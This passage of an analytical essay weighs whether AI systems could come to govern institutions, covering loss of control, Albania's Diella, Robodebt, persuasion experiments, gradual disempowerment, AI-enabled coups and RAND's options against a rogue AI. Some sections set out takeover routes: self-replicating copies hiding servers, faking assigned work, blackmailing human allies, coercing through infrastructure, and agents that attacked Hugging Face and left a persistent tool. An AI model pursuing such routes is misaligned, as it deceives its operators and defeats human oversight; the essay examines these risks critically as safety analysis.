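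An AI system would not govern a society just by settling decisions, or just by being indispensable. Traffic lights determine when thousands of drivers stop, but they don't govern, because the council can retime them in an afternoon. A power grid doesn't govern either, because it makes no decisions, even though no country can do without one for long.

Overruling can be slow and indirect. A finance minister often can't reverse an independent central bank's decision on interest rates, but parliament can change the law that gives the bank its independence. By this test, governing is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on who is trying to overrule the system. A system might be easy for a government to overrule but nearly impossible for the citizens it affects.

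The last two questions are linked. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability q that the system is wrong in a given case, that a wrong decision would do harm H, and that overruling it would cost C in time and trouble. She has reason to step in only if

q × H > C

If a wrong decision by an AI system costs £1,000 and overruling it takes £100 worth of work, overruling is worthwhile for the person overseeing the system only if she thinks the chance of error is above 10 percent. If the system is wrong in 20 percent of cases but she believes the figure is 2 percent, she will let every decision stand. The system then decides every case, even though she still has the legal right to intervene.

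Experimental evidence suggests that people behave roughly like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, which raises C, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI, which presumably lowers q. In a clinical study cited in the same report, clinicians became about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. People who lose a skill this way also become worse at noticing when the machine is wrong. However, labelling data is very different from running a ministry, and the report treats the idea that such effects could add up across a society as highly speculative.

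### Active and passive loss of control

The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes two ways people can lose control of AI. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, whether or not anyone designed or instructed them to. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop meaningfully overseeing them, because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast, or because nobody has much incentive to check. Uuk and colleagues add that competitive pressure and strong trust in AI can lead people to delegate these decisions.

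A system that resists oversight makes itself harder to overrule or hides the need to overrule it. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it learned what they had done only after Hugging Face had shut them out. People can also lose control passively, without any system resisting them. The official in the example above has lost control of her caseload to a program, even though it would accept any correction she made.

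Most research has focused on unintended active loss of control, according to the 2025 report. Uuk and colleagues' review also leaves out losses of control that don't involve power-seeking. There is therefore less evidence for passive loss of control, which may reflect what researchers chose to study more than how likely it is.

Experts also disagree about how complete the loss of control must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the later safety report's definition, under which regaining control must be "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be no clear path to regaining control, and includes both passive and active loss. The stricter definition suits people who plan for catastrophes, but it is too strict for a single benefits office, which its software could control long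 before replacing that software became extremely costly.

Losing control is also a broader notion than being governed. If AI systems govern an institution, its people have lost control of the decisions concerned. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption. For example, a swarm of copies that wrecked a country's payment system would leave the government with less control over the economy, but the swarm wouldn't be running it. A disaster caused by runaway copies could therefore be very serious without satisfying premise 4.

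### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) describes AI government that works. In the middle of the 21st century, four great computers, the Machines, plan the world's economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about small errors that shouldn't occur, such as a surplus of steel and a delay in building a canal. He suspects that an anti-Machine movement is sabotaging the plans by not following them.

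The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains to Byerley that the Machines allow for disobedience when they calculate their next instructions, and that the errors are deliberate. Each error slightly damages the career of somebody in the movement, because the Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer if the movement destroyed them. Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had a say, since it was always at the mercy of economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war.

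The Machines govern, although Byerley holds the office. Managers are free to ignore an instruction, but this has no effect because the Machines compensate for it. Shutting them down would end the world's peace and prosperity. Worst of all, until Calvin works it out, nobody knows the Machines are making decisions that people might want to overrule. Calvin herself approves of what they are doing.

Calvin's answer to Byerley is weaker than it sounds, because people at the mercy of the weather can build dykes and barns without the weather quietly ruining the engineers in response. A better defence is that the Machines' design forbids them to harm humanity. They therefore can't do as they please, and on Pettit's definition they may not dominate anyone. But the Machines decide for themselves what harms humanity, and nobody can correct their mistakes. Pettit would count a ruler as constrained only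 if the people it ruled could enforce the constraint.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all the government's tenders. If that had happened, an AI system would have decided which private companies received public money.

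It hasn't happened so far. Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, and has no staff, building or budget of its own, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that Diella's part in public tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told the network that the project was still in development and that the technical specifications had only just been finished. Denisa Kele, who teaches computing in Tirana, doubted from the start that such a chatbot could do a ministry's work. A computer science student could build one, she told the German broadcaster ZDF, as reported by von Rechenberg, in *Korruptionsbekämpfung per KI?*

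The government still plans to use AI in procurement. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reports that it announced a second assistant, Gjoni, on 17 November 2026. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* describes a system in which AI analyses risks and prepares documents, while Diella manages a virtual file on each business. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has also spoken of AI in procurement as still to come, and gives the following autumn as the target in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a government notice from the Media and Information Agency.

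#### What the court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that concern Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The court found that the decrees only made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister. They did not appoint Diella as a minister, although DW had called Diella "officially a Cabinet minister".

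The court published its full reasons a month later. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* summarises them. The judges described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They said that responsibility always stays with the official or body that holds the legal power, that people must supervise such systems, and that it must be possible to suspend a system if somebody may have tampered with its data.

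These principles are a good answer to who could overrule Diella, but they have limits. The court rejected the case mainly because the decrees were not general rules of the kind it can review, and one judge objected that the majority had gone beyond what the members of parliament had asked. A court also cannot make an official read what she signs. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the European Movement in Albania, Brojka (2026) argues that the country's ambitions have run ahead of the legal, institutional and technical foundations that safe use of AI would need.

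#### Applying the test to Diella

Diella does not govern, because it has a title but awards no known contracts and could be switched off with only some embarrassment. The planned system deserves more attention because a risk score could exclude a company before any official compared the bids. The official would then choose among the remaining companies, believing that she had made the whole decision herself.

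Rama has promised that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand and that it will not be "closed off on Diella's screen", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This is a better safeguard than a quick check by a busy official, because a company that has just lost a contract has a strong reason to look for mistakes. But the company would need to see both the paperwork and how the system calculates the scores. Tomi Kallashi, a computing expert in Tirana who has followed the project from the beginning, told ZDF that nobody has explained what data Diella uses or how it was trained.

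Whether an AI system governs also depends on who controls it. Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, over allegations that its managers rigged tenders for a criminal group. AKSHI's director is under house arrest. El País reports that nothing so far suggests anyone used Diella for this. But Kele warned that an AI minister programmed by corrupt officials could become a well-disguised tool for abuse. Those officials would then be governing through a minister that has no family or finances to investigate.

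### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage automated decisions can do even when no AI system governs. From 2016 to 2019, the government used an automated process to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax office held only annual figures, so when people didn't supply better information, the system divided the year's income evenly across fortnights.

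Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so it looks as if she was working while she claimed. The system would calculate a debt she didn't owe, and she had to prove this with payslips that might be several years old.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it agreed to refund about A$720 million to some 370,000 people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

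The system was very hard for the person with the debt notice to overrule. She had to find old records and deal with an overloaded agency. Many people paid because they assumed the government's figures were right. In the formula, C was high and q was too low.

Ministers and senior officials, by contrast, could have stopped the scheme on any day, and some had good reason to. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law, and from 2017 a tribunal ruled against individual debts. The department didn't appeal against those rulings or change course.

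By the overruling test, people governed Australia's benefits system throughout, though badly. The software only did arithmetic and had no aims or ability to resist. Blaming it would excuse the people who kept it running. The case weakens the hope that a formal right to overrule software will protect anybody, because officials may prefer not to use it. A more capable system would make this problem worse if its mistakes were harder to demonstrate than an averaging error.

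### Would competent AI rule be objectionable?

A system that governs better than people do is harder to judge than Robodebt, which is easy to condemn because it was incompetent. Diella's avatar promised parliament decisions free of prejudice, favouritism, nepotism and corruption, which is a serious attraction in a country with a long record of rigged tenders. People who defend human rule often make the mistake of comparing an imperfect machine with an ideal parliament rather than their actual one.

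Many people seem open to the idea. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries, including China and the United States, whether they would support replacing some national members of parliament with an algorithm. About 51 percent of the Europeans said yes. In Spain 66 percent were in favour, while in Britain 69 percent were against. But in the university's 2019 survey, only about a quarter of Europeans wanted AI to make important decisions about running their country. The 2021 proposal would also have removed some politicians, which may explain much of the difference. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and few respondents had used anything like it, so they are weak evidence of what people think now.

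Some proposals would keep citizens in charge. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo suggested that every citizen could have a software agent that learned their views and voted on laws for them. Citizens who disliked how their agent voted could retrain it or vote themselves. This system would pass the overruling test as long as people paid attention to what their agents were doing.

The philosopher John Danaher made the best-known objection in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). (Algocracy is rule by algorithm.) Roughly, his argument is this:

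1. Public decisions are legitimate only if the procedures that produce them are open to human participation and understanding.
2. Relying on algorithms makes it harder for people to take part in those procedures and to understand them.
3. Relying on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions themselves are good.

An obvious reply to the first step is that not everyone has to understand an institution's decisions, as long as some people outside it do and can act on what they know. Few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, and most accept the result. But they can find economists who do understand it, and parliament can summon the bank's governor, ask why rates went up and eventually appoint someone else. This reply would not apply to a system whose reasoning no expert could follow.

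One might also give up the first step and judge governments only by their results. The philosopher David Estlund, whose work Danaher drew on, expressed the difficulty with this by asking would-be expert rulers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. Somebody who cares only about results would answer that government is different, because bad policy kills people who never agreed to it. This is a real objection to insisting on human rule, and it gets stronger as the gap between what people and machines can achieve grows.

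Danaher considered two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of some decisions, but they would then lose the benefits. Or they could adapt, for example by having humans review the results or by improving their own ability to follow the reasoning. He doubted that either would succeed without people giving up other things they value. But the second step of his argument is less certain than this pessimism suggests. A system that could accurately explain a tax law to each voter in plain words might leave people better able to take part than they are today.

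Citizens might try to make AI rule legitimate by voting for it. If they could vote the AI out at the next election, and would know when they had reason to, it would be serving them as a very able civil service. If they couldn't vote it out, their decision would also bind every later generation, who had no chance to object. The 2021 survey of Europeans didn't ask which arrangement respondents had in mind.

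## How AI systems could gain power over institutions

AI systems could also come to govern without anyone voting for it. According to premise 4, copies that can sustain themselves could gain control over institutions, perhaps by threatening, paying or persuading people. Institutions might also hand over so much of their work to AI that they could no longer function without it. Large numbers alone would not give AI systems this control, since chickens outnumber people by about three to one but don't control any institutions.

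### The argument from numbers

The best-known case that numbers would matter is Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Earlier writers had mostly imagined systems far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI systems were only about as capable as skilled people working from home. His argument runs roughly as follows:

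1. Training a model takes far more computing than running it.
2. Whoever trains the first model with human-level skills can therefore use the same hardware to run a huge number of copies.
3. The copies can earn money to rent more hardware and do research that lets more of them run on it.
4. Their numbers and resources could soon rival humanity's.
5. If they worked together against people, they could win.

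The second step rests on a division:

number of copies = computing used in training ÷ computing needed to run one copy for a year

For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing power used for training could run about 317 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates that, for a model built around 2036, it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number is equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces.

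These copies would belong to the company that trained the model, because the company has the hardware. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the copying, since it is profitable. Runaway copies would have much less computing power, especially if they had to run on hijacked household devices.

Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems want to defeat humanity and coordinate to do it, so his post doesn't show that a takeover is likely. But the conditional claim is hard to deny, because several hundred million skilled remote workers with a common purpose would have considerable power, whether they were humans or AI systems.

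Karnofsky argues that, because people could unplug their servers, the copies would look for property where nobody could shut them down. They might get human allies to rent it, or keep using a company's servers while faking the work the company expected. From such a "headquarters" they could make money, develop weapons and recruit more people.

### Coercion through infrastructure

Copies that had broken into a power grid or a payment network could threaten to shut it down. Their influence would depend on what the victims expected to happen if they gave in. Let H be the harm and K the cost of meeting the demand. Let p be the chance of the harm if the victims refuse, and p′ the chance if they comply. Giving in is worthwhile only if

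(p − p′) × H > K

Suppose a blackout would cost a city £100 million, and the chance of one is 50 percent if the city refuses a demand and 10 percent if it complies. Complying is then worth up to £40 million. If the chance after complying is still 45 percent, complying is worth at most £5 million.

Replication raises p, because removing one copy doesn't end the threat. But it may also raise p′, because one copy's promise doesn't bind the others, and a city that had paid one copy might get the same demand from another. A population of copies would have to control its members before it could sell protection.

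Collecting a ransom is also much easier than governing. In May 2021 criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the authorities recovered most of the bitcoin within weeks. The criminals never gained a say in running the company. To govern by threats, AI copies would have to keep those threats credible for years while the victims fixed security flaws, installed manual controls and hunted for the copies.

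The copies would also depend on the systems they threatened, since their hardware needs electricity and spare parts that people supply. A blackout would shut down many copies. Karnofsky replies that AI systems without bodies could recruit people and operate robots and military equipment remotely, and that a well-armed headquarters might deter attack as some small countries do. But someone would first have to build and connect those robots and weapons. The threat would be far more serious in a country whose army already ran on AI, because that country would have handed over much of its power beforehand.

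AI systems that need human labour could still control people, just as kings ruled the farmers who fed them. The workers who keep the machines running could put pressure on the AI systems only by stopping work together, and a strike would hurt the workers too if AI ran their hospitals. Depending on these workers would give the copies a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content. Butler made a similar prediction about steam engines. That reason would weaken as robots took over more physical work.

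### Money and hired help

Copies of an AI system that earned more than they cost to run could hire people instead of threatening them. Those people could rent servers, lobby ministers or buy advertising. An AI system can't sign a lease in its own name, but a person or a shell company could sign for it, and the people it hired might not know that an AI system was paying them.

An AI that replicates gains workers and income, but money it spends on politics can't go toward making more copies. At November's rents, a copy of Qwen3.5-122B would need about $5,500 a month to cover its costs and replace losses of 30 percent. If 100,000 such copies each earned $6,000 a month, they would have $50 million a month left over, or $600 million a year. Companies and interest groups spend more than $4 billion a year lobbying the US federal government alone. The copies would be a major lobby, but other lobbies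 would oppose them. The example is also very generous, because no self-replicating AI is known to have covered its own costs.

Hired people are also a weak point, because a front man who holds the money in his own name can keep it or go to the police. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might keep their allies loyal with blackmail, or with genuine promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. Such promises would do little to persuade someone who doubted that the AIs would ever take charge.

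An AI company with a profitable product can own buildings, sue people who steal from it and hire lobbyists openly. If wealth can bring AI systems political control, authorised systems are much closer to gaining it than unauthorised ones.

### Persuasion

Persuasion takes fewer resources than threats or bribes, and current models are very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

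The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved opinions a further 4.6 points. The debaters then had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

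The same pattern appeared when money was at stake. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, AI only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with a larger number of checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was inaccurate.

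Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how people responded to a new request about four and a half months later.

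Replication would let an AI system reach more people. Talking to 10 million voters for 14 minutes each, the typical length in the first experiment, takes about 2.3 million hours. About 3,200 copies holding one conversation at a time could do it in a month. But a political party could pay an AI company for that many conversations, so this scale doesn't require runaway copies. Getting 10 million people to talk to a stranger for that long is much harder than running the copies, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. They also point out that persuaders have to get past platforms' identity checks, and that the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is.

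The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay AI as Normal Technology, expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result makes this look doubtful but doesn't refute it, because many people are glad to give a few pence to a children's charity. Persuading a minister to give up her own powers would be a proper test.

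A few officials could be a better target for persuasion than an electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with unintended aims could influence the people who audit them. An official who consults an AI assistant every day would also hear its views repeatedly, so it would matter less that the effect of a single conversation fades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. However, an assistant can influence an official this way only after the official's department has adopted it.

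### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions let AI systems in because they do some work better or more cheaply than people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could leave people permanently without influence even if no AI system ever seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
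2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, because wealth buys political influence and political influence brings wealth.
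6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

About 60 percent of US economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. The economy serves people fairly well because it mostly consists of people working for each other. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, and one that depends on soldiers has to give orders they will obey.

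One of these ties is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, because they need less from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes those states less accountable. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing could be in the same position. Its citizens might still vote, but its rulers could have much less reason to respect the result.

Protecting people from AI's effects in one part of society can leave them with less power in another. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people might become richer in the process. In their milder scenario, the economy grows quickly while human choices have less and less effect on it. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid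 people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford even necessities.

One of the pressures behind the six steps is that AI models are easy to copy. Training an accountant takes years, and a firm that needs a second one has to find another person, but it can start a second copy of a model as soon as it has the computing power. The firm itself makes these copies, for ordinary business reasons, and none of the six steps requires unauthorised copying.

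#### Whether people stop checking

Firms and governments could have people review what AI systems do, but this would preserve human influence only if the reviewers caught mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the labelling experiment mentioned earlier, in which people corrected fewer errors when correcting took more effort. The participants checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers offered some of them a bonus for accuracy, but it had no consistent effect.

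That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get careful oversight by paying for it. With a bonus at stake, a person checking for errors loses more money when she misses one, which should make her check more carefully. But a small payment in an online task is a weak incentive compared with the prospect of losing a medical licence.

Professionals seem less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Other studies of such experts did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point,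 the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task and reports a rate of automation bias below 10 percent in both groups.

So people who know their work and care about the result don't automatically approve whatever an AI recommends. But delegating work to AI may make such people scarce, an effect that a short experiment with today's experts can't measure. A ministry that has used AI for its casework for ten years will have few staff who ever did that work themselves.

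#### Whether people fight back

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who are losing their jobs and influence can strike, organise and elect politicians who promise to stop it. People may even act before the losses begin. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers' fear that a bank will fail makes it fail. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

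Jedlička is right that a society would be unlikely to become dependent on AI without resistance, but that resistance could fail. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, and they think AI could help governments predict and suppress protests. Jedlička doesn't claim that the opposition would win, only that a gradual decline isn't the only possible future.

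### Slow adoption and institutional checks

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that institutions will hand over so much power so soon. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a new ability affects society only after a company turns the model into a product, people learn to use it, and then organisations and laws change. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to intervene. They also argue that a model can't remove the limits on its power by improving itself, because many of them lie outside the model.

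Their evidence is that people adopt AI more slowly than headlines suggest. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but institutions can be slow even when the technology is ready. Albania, for example, took a year to settle the technical specifications for Diella.

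*AI as Normal Technology* is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to control a government soon after it becomes capable of running one. It is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe is slow by definition. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't show it will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

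Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems caused by the delay are well known. An institution that takes decades to install a better system could also take decades to remove an AI system it regretted adopting.

Governments can also act quickly when they want to. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. Officials seem to have feared that its hacking abilities would be misused, and they also worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve more customers as well as the government. It is reassuring that a government would check an AI company to prevent misuse, but less so that it would also act to protect its own supply of a powerful model.

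### Rivalry among AI systems

AI systems might also limit each other's power, because they have different makers and instructions, and many would work for people whom a takeover would harm. Andrew made this point against Warwick in 1999. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI. He thinks it fails if AI systems share goals that differ from ours and coordinate, because then only the total resources on each side matter.

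This argument depends mostly on whether AI systems would cooperate with each other. Copies of one model might find it easy, since each can predict how the others will reason. But a takeover on Karnofsky's scale would be much harder without the help of rival companies' models, including the ones people use to watch for trouble. There is little evidence either way. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the agents in July's incident coordinated, but also came into conflict and duplicated each other's work. Those agents came from a single company and mostly ran on a single model.

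Rivalry between AI systems makes it harder for copies to rule by threats, money or persuasion, because other systems can repair the grid, outspend them or argue back. But rivalry among the systems' owners encourages delegation. Firms and armies hand decisions to AI partly because they fear falling behind competitors that do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI systems forming an alliance, and it becomes stronger as competition among the owners increases.

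### People who use AI to seize power

A president or the head of an AI company who wanted to seize power with AI would already have money, compute and legal authority, which a runaway copy of an AI system would start without. They also wouldn't need an AI system with ambitions of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends, including to undermine democracy, than about AI systems escaping control.

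Anyone who seizes a state has always needed the cooperation of many people, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how coup leaders could avoid such refusals by replacing people with obedient AI systems.

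Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Somebody at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into models that the government then buys and uses. Or a small group could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking. The persuasion experiments suggest a milder version of the third danger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a company that supplies the most persuasive AI could tilt public debate by deciding which positions the AI will argue for.

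A coup of this kind needs a great many AI copies, but the plotters or their institutions would start them deliberately. Today's armies consist mainly of people, and giving AI control of enough weapons to defeat them would take years and involve many people who might object. Still, the plotters can skip several of the hardest steps in Karnofsky's story, such as hiding their servers and finding a front man. I therefore think any estimate of the danger should include human plotters, who are probably likelier culprits than AI systems.

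AI would not necessarily govern after such a coup. A dictator who could overrule his AI systems would be governing through them. But if he depended on them to tell him what was happening in the country and to guard him from his rivals, he might lose the ability to overrule them and not notice.

### Whether AI rule needs unauthorised copies

AI systems could come to govern a society without making unauthorised copies of themselves. Institutions could delegate so many decisions to them that the systems end up in charge, or a dictator could lose control of the systems that put him in power. Either could happen with every copy running on hardware that its owner had paid for. Governing a society would take many copies, since one couldn't handle millions of tax returns and court cases at once, but people are already willing to start as many as they can use.

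Self-replication is also not enough for AI systems to govern. Copies could survive for years on neglected televisions, as ordinary computer worms do, without influencing a single official. To govern, they would also need to manage an institution competently, keep control of it after people first responded, and get thousands of people to cooperate.

It may be helpful, most obviously for coercion, where backup copies make a threat harder to end. Even this depends on how people react. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems come to govern through delegation or a coup. An outbreak of runaway copies adds a 2 percent chance that the copies gain control themselves, but it also frightens governments into rules that cut the other chance to 7 percent. The total is then

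0.02 + 0.98 × 0.07 ≈ 0.089

or about 9 percent, slightly less than without the outbreak. With a milder reaction, the total would rise. (The figures are invented.)

Self-replication would help an AI system gain power most if an institution had already delegated work to it. Suppose a ministry relies on an AI system to pay pensions and decides to replace it. Even if the system runs only on the ministry's servers, the ministry has to find another way to pay pensions. If the system has also placed copies elsewhere, with the records and passwords it needs to interfere, the ministry has to do this while dealing with an opponent it can't switch off.

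## Could people stop the process or undo it?

According to premise 5, people could not take control back from AI systems that had gained it. Whether they could depends largely on what they would have to switch off.

### From one program to a system everyone needs

A single running program is easy to stop. Whoever controls the machine can end the program or unplug the machine, as long as they know the program is running.

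Stopping everything that one operator runs is harder, because somebody has to find it all first. An AI company may be running tens of thousands of agents, and some of them may have launched helpers or collected passwords to other people's systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face installed a tool on its servers that would have stayed there after OpenAI switched the agents off. But an operator controls its own hardware and has the right to shut it down.

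Nobody controls every copy of an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the risks from such a model spread internationally and irreversibly once the weights are released. The developer can't tell who still has the file, because copies can be kept on disconnected disks. If 100,000 people had the file and governments persuaded 99.9 percent of them to delete it, a hundred people would still have it, and any of them could publish it again. Governments could end an outbreak without destroying every file, but they might have to keep removing running copies for as long as anyone has the file.

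When an institution depends on an AI system, people may know exactly where it runs and have the right to stop it, but be unable to afford to. Suppose a ministry loses £50 million for each day without the system that pays pensions. If setting up a replacement takes 60 days, switching the system off costs £3 billion. If trained staff with simpler software can take over in two days, it costs £100 million. Almost everyone would support removing a runaway worm, but pensioners would have good reason to oppose switching off the system that pays them. The worst case is an institution that can't do without a model whose copies also run where the institution can't shut them down.

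Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has done. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't get stolen data back from everyone who has seen it. A ministry that dismissed its experienced caseworkers might need years to train new ones.

### Emergency measures on a global scale

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of humanity or the US government. Vermeer examined electromagnetic pulses, AI tools that would fight the rogue system, and a shutdown of the internet.

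The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out without doing it. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large computing centres may be especially well shielded. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. These might wreck the power grids people would need to fight back, while leaving many of the chips intact. Other nuclear states could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

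Shutting down the internet would also be difficult because no single control can turn it off. Data can travel by many routes, and most of the large network companies whose cooperation the United States would need are probably based abroad. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and satellites and private links would still carry some traffic if every cable failed. Disabling the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses might be more feasible, but a capable AI system could use the numbers directly. A shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and factories. At best, it would keep the copies from spreading, and people would then have to remove them without the internet to coordinate.

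Vermeer thinks AI tools are relatively more likely to work, although he calls them highly speculative. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread to the same machines as the rogue system and use up their computing power. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue system. These tools could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system might have only the computing power it could steal. But a tool restricted enough to stay under control might be too weak to defeat the rogue system, and a less restricted one could become a second runaway system. A built-in kill switch would help people to stop the vermin afterwards, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it first.

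Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and make plans with each other before a crisis. His findings strongly support premise 5 in the extreme case he chose, in which the AI system can survive without people to maintain its hardware. No present system can do that. He also left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would work much better against copies that depend on a few thousand rented chips. People might therefore be quite capable of ending an early outbreak even if they could not stop a mature AI takeover.

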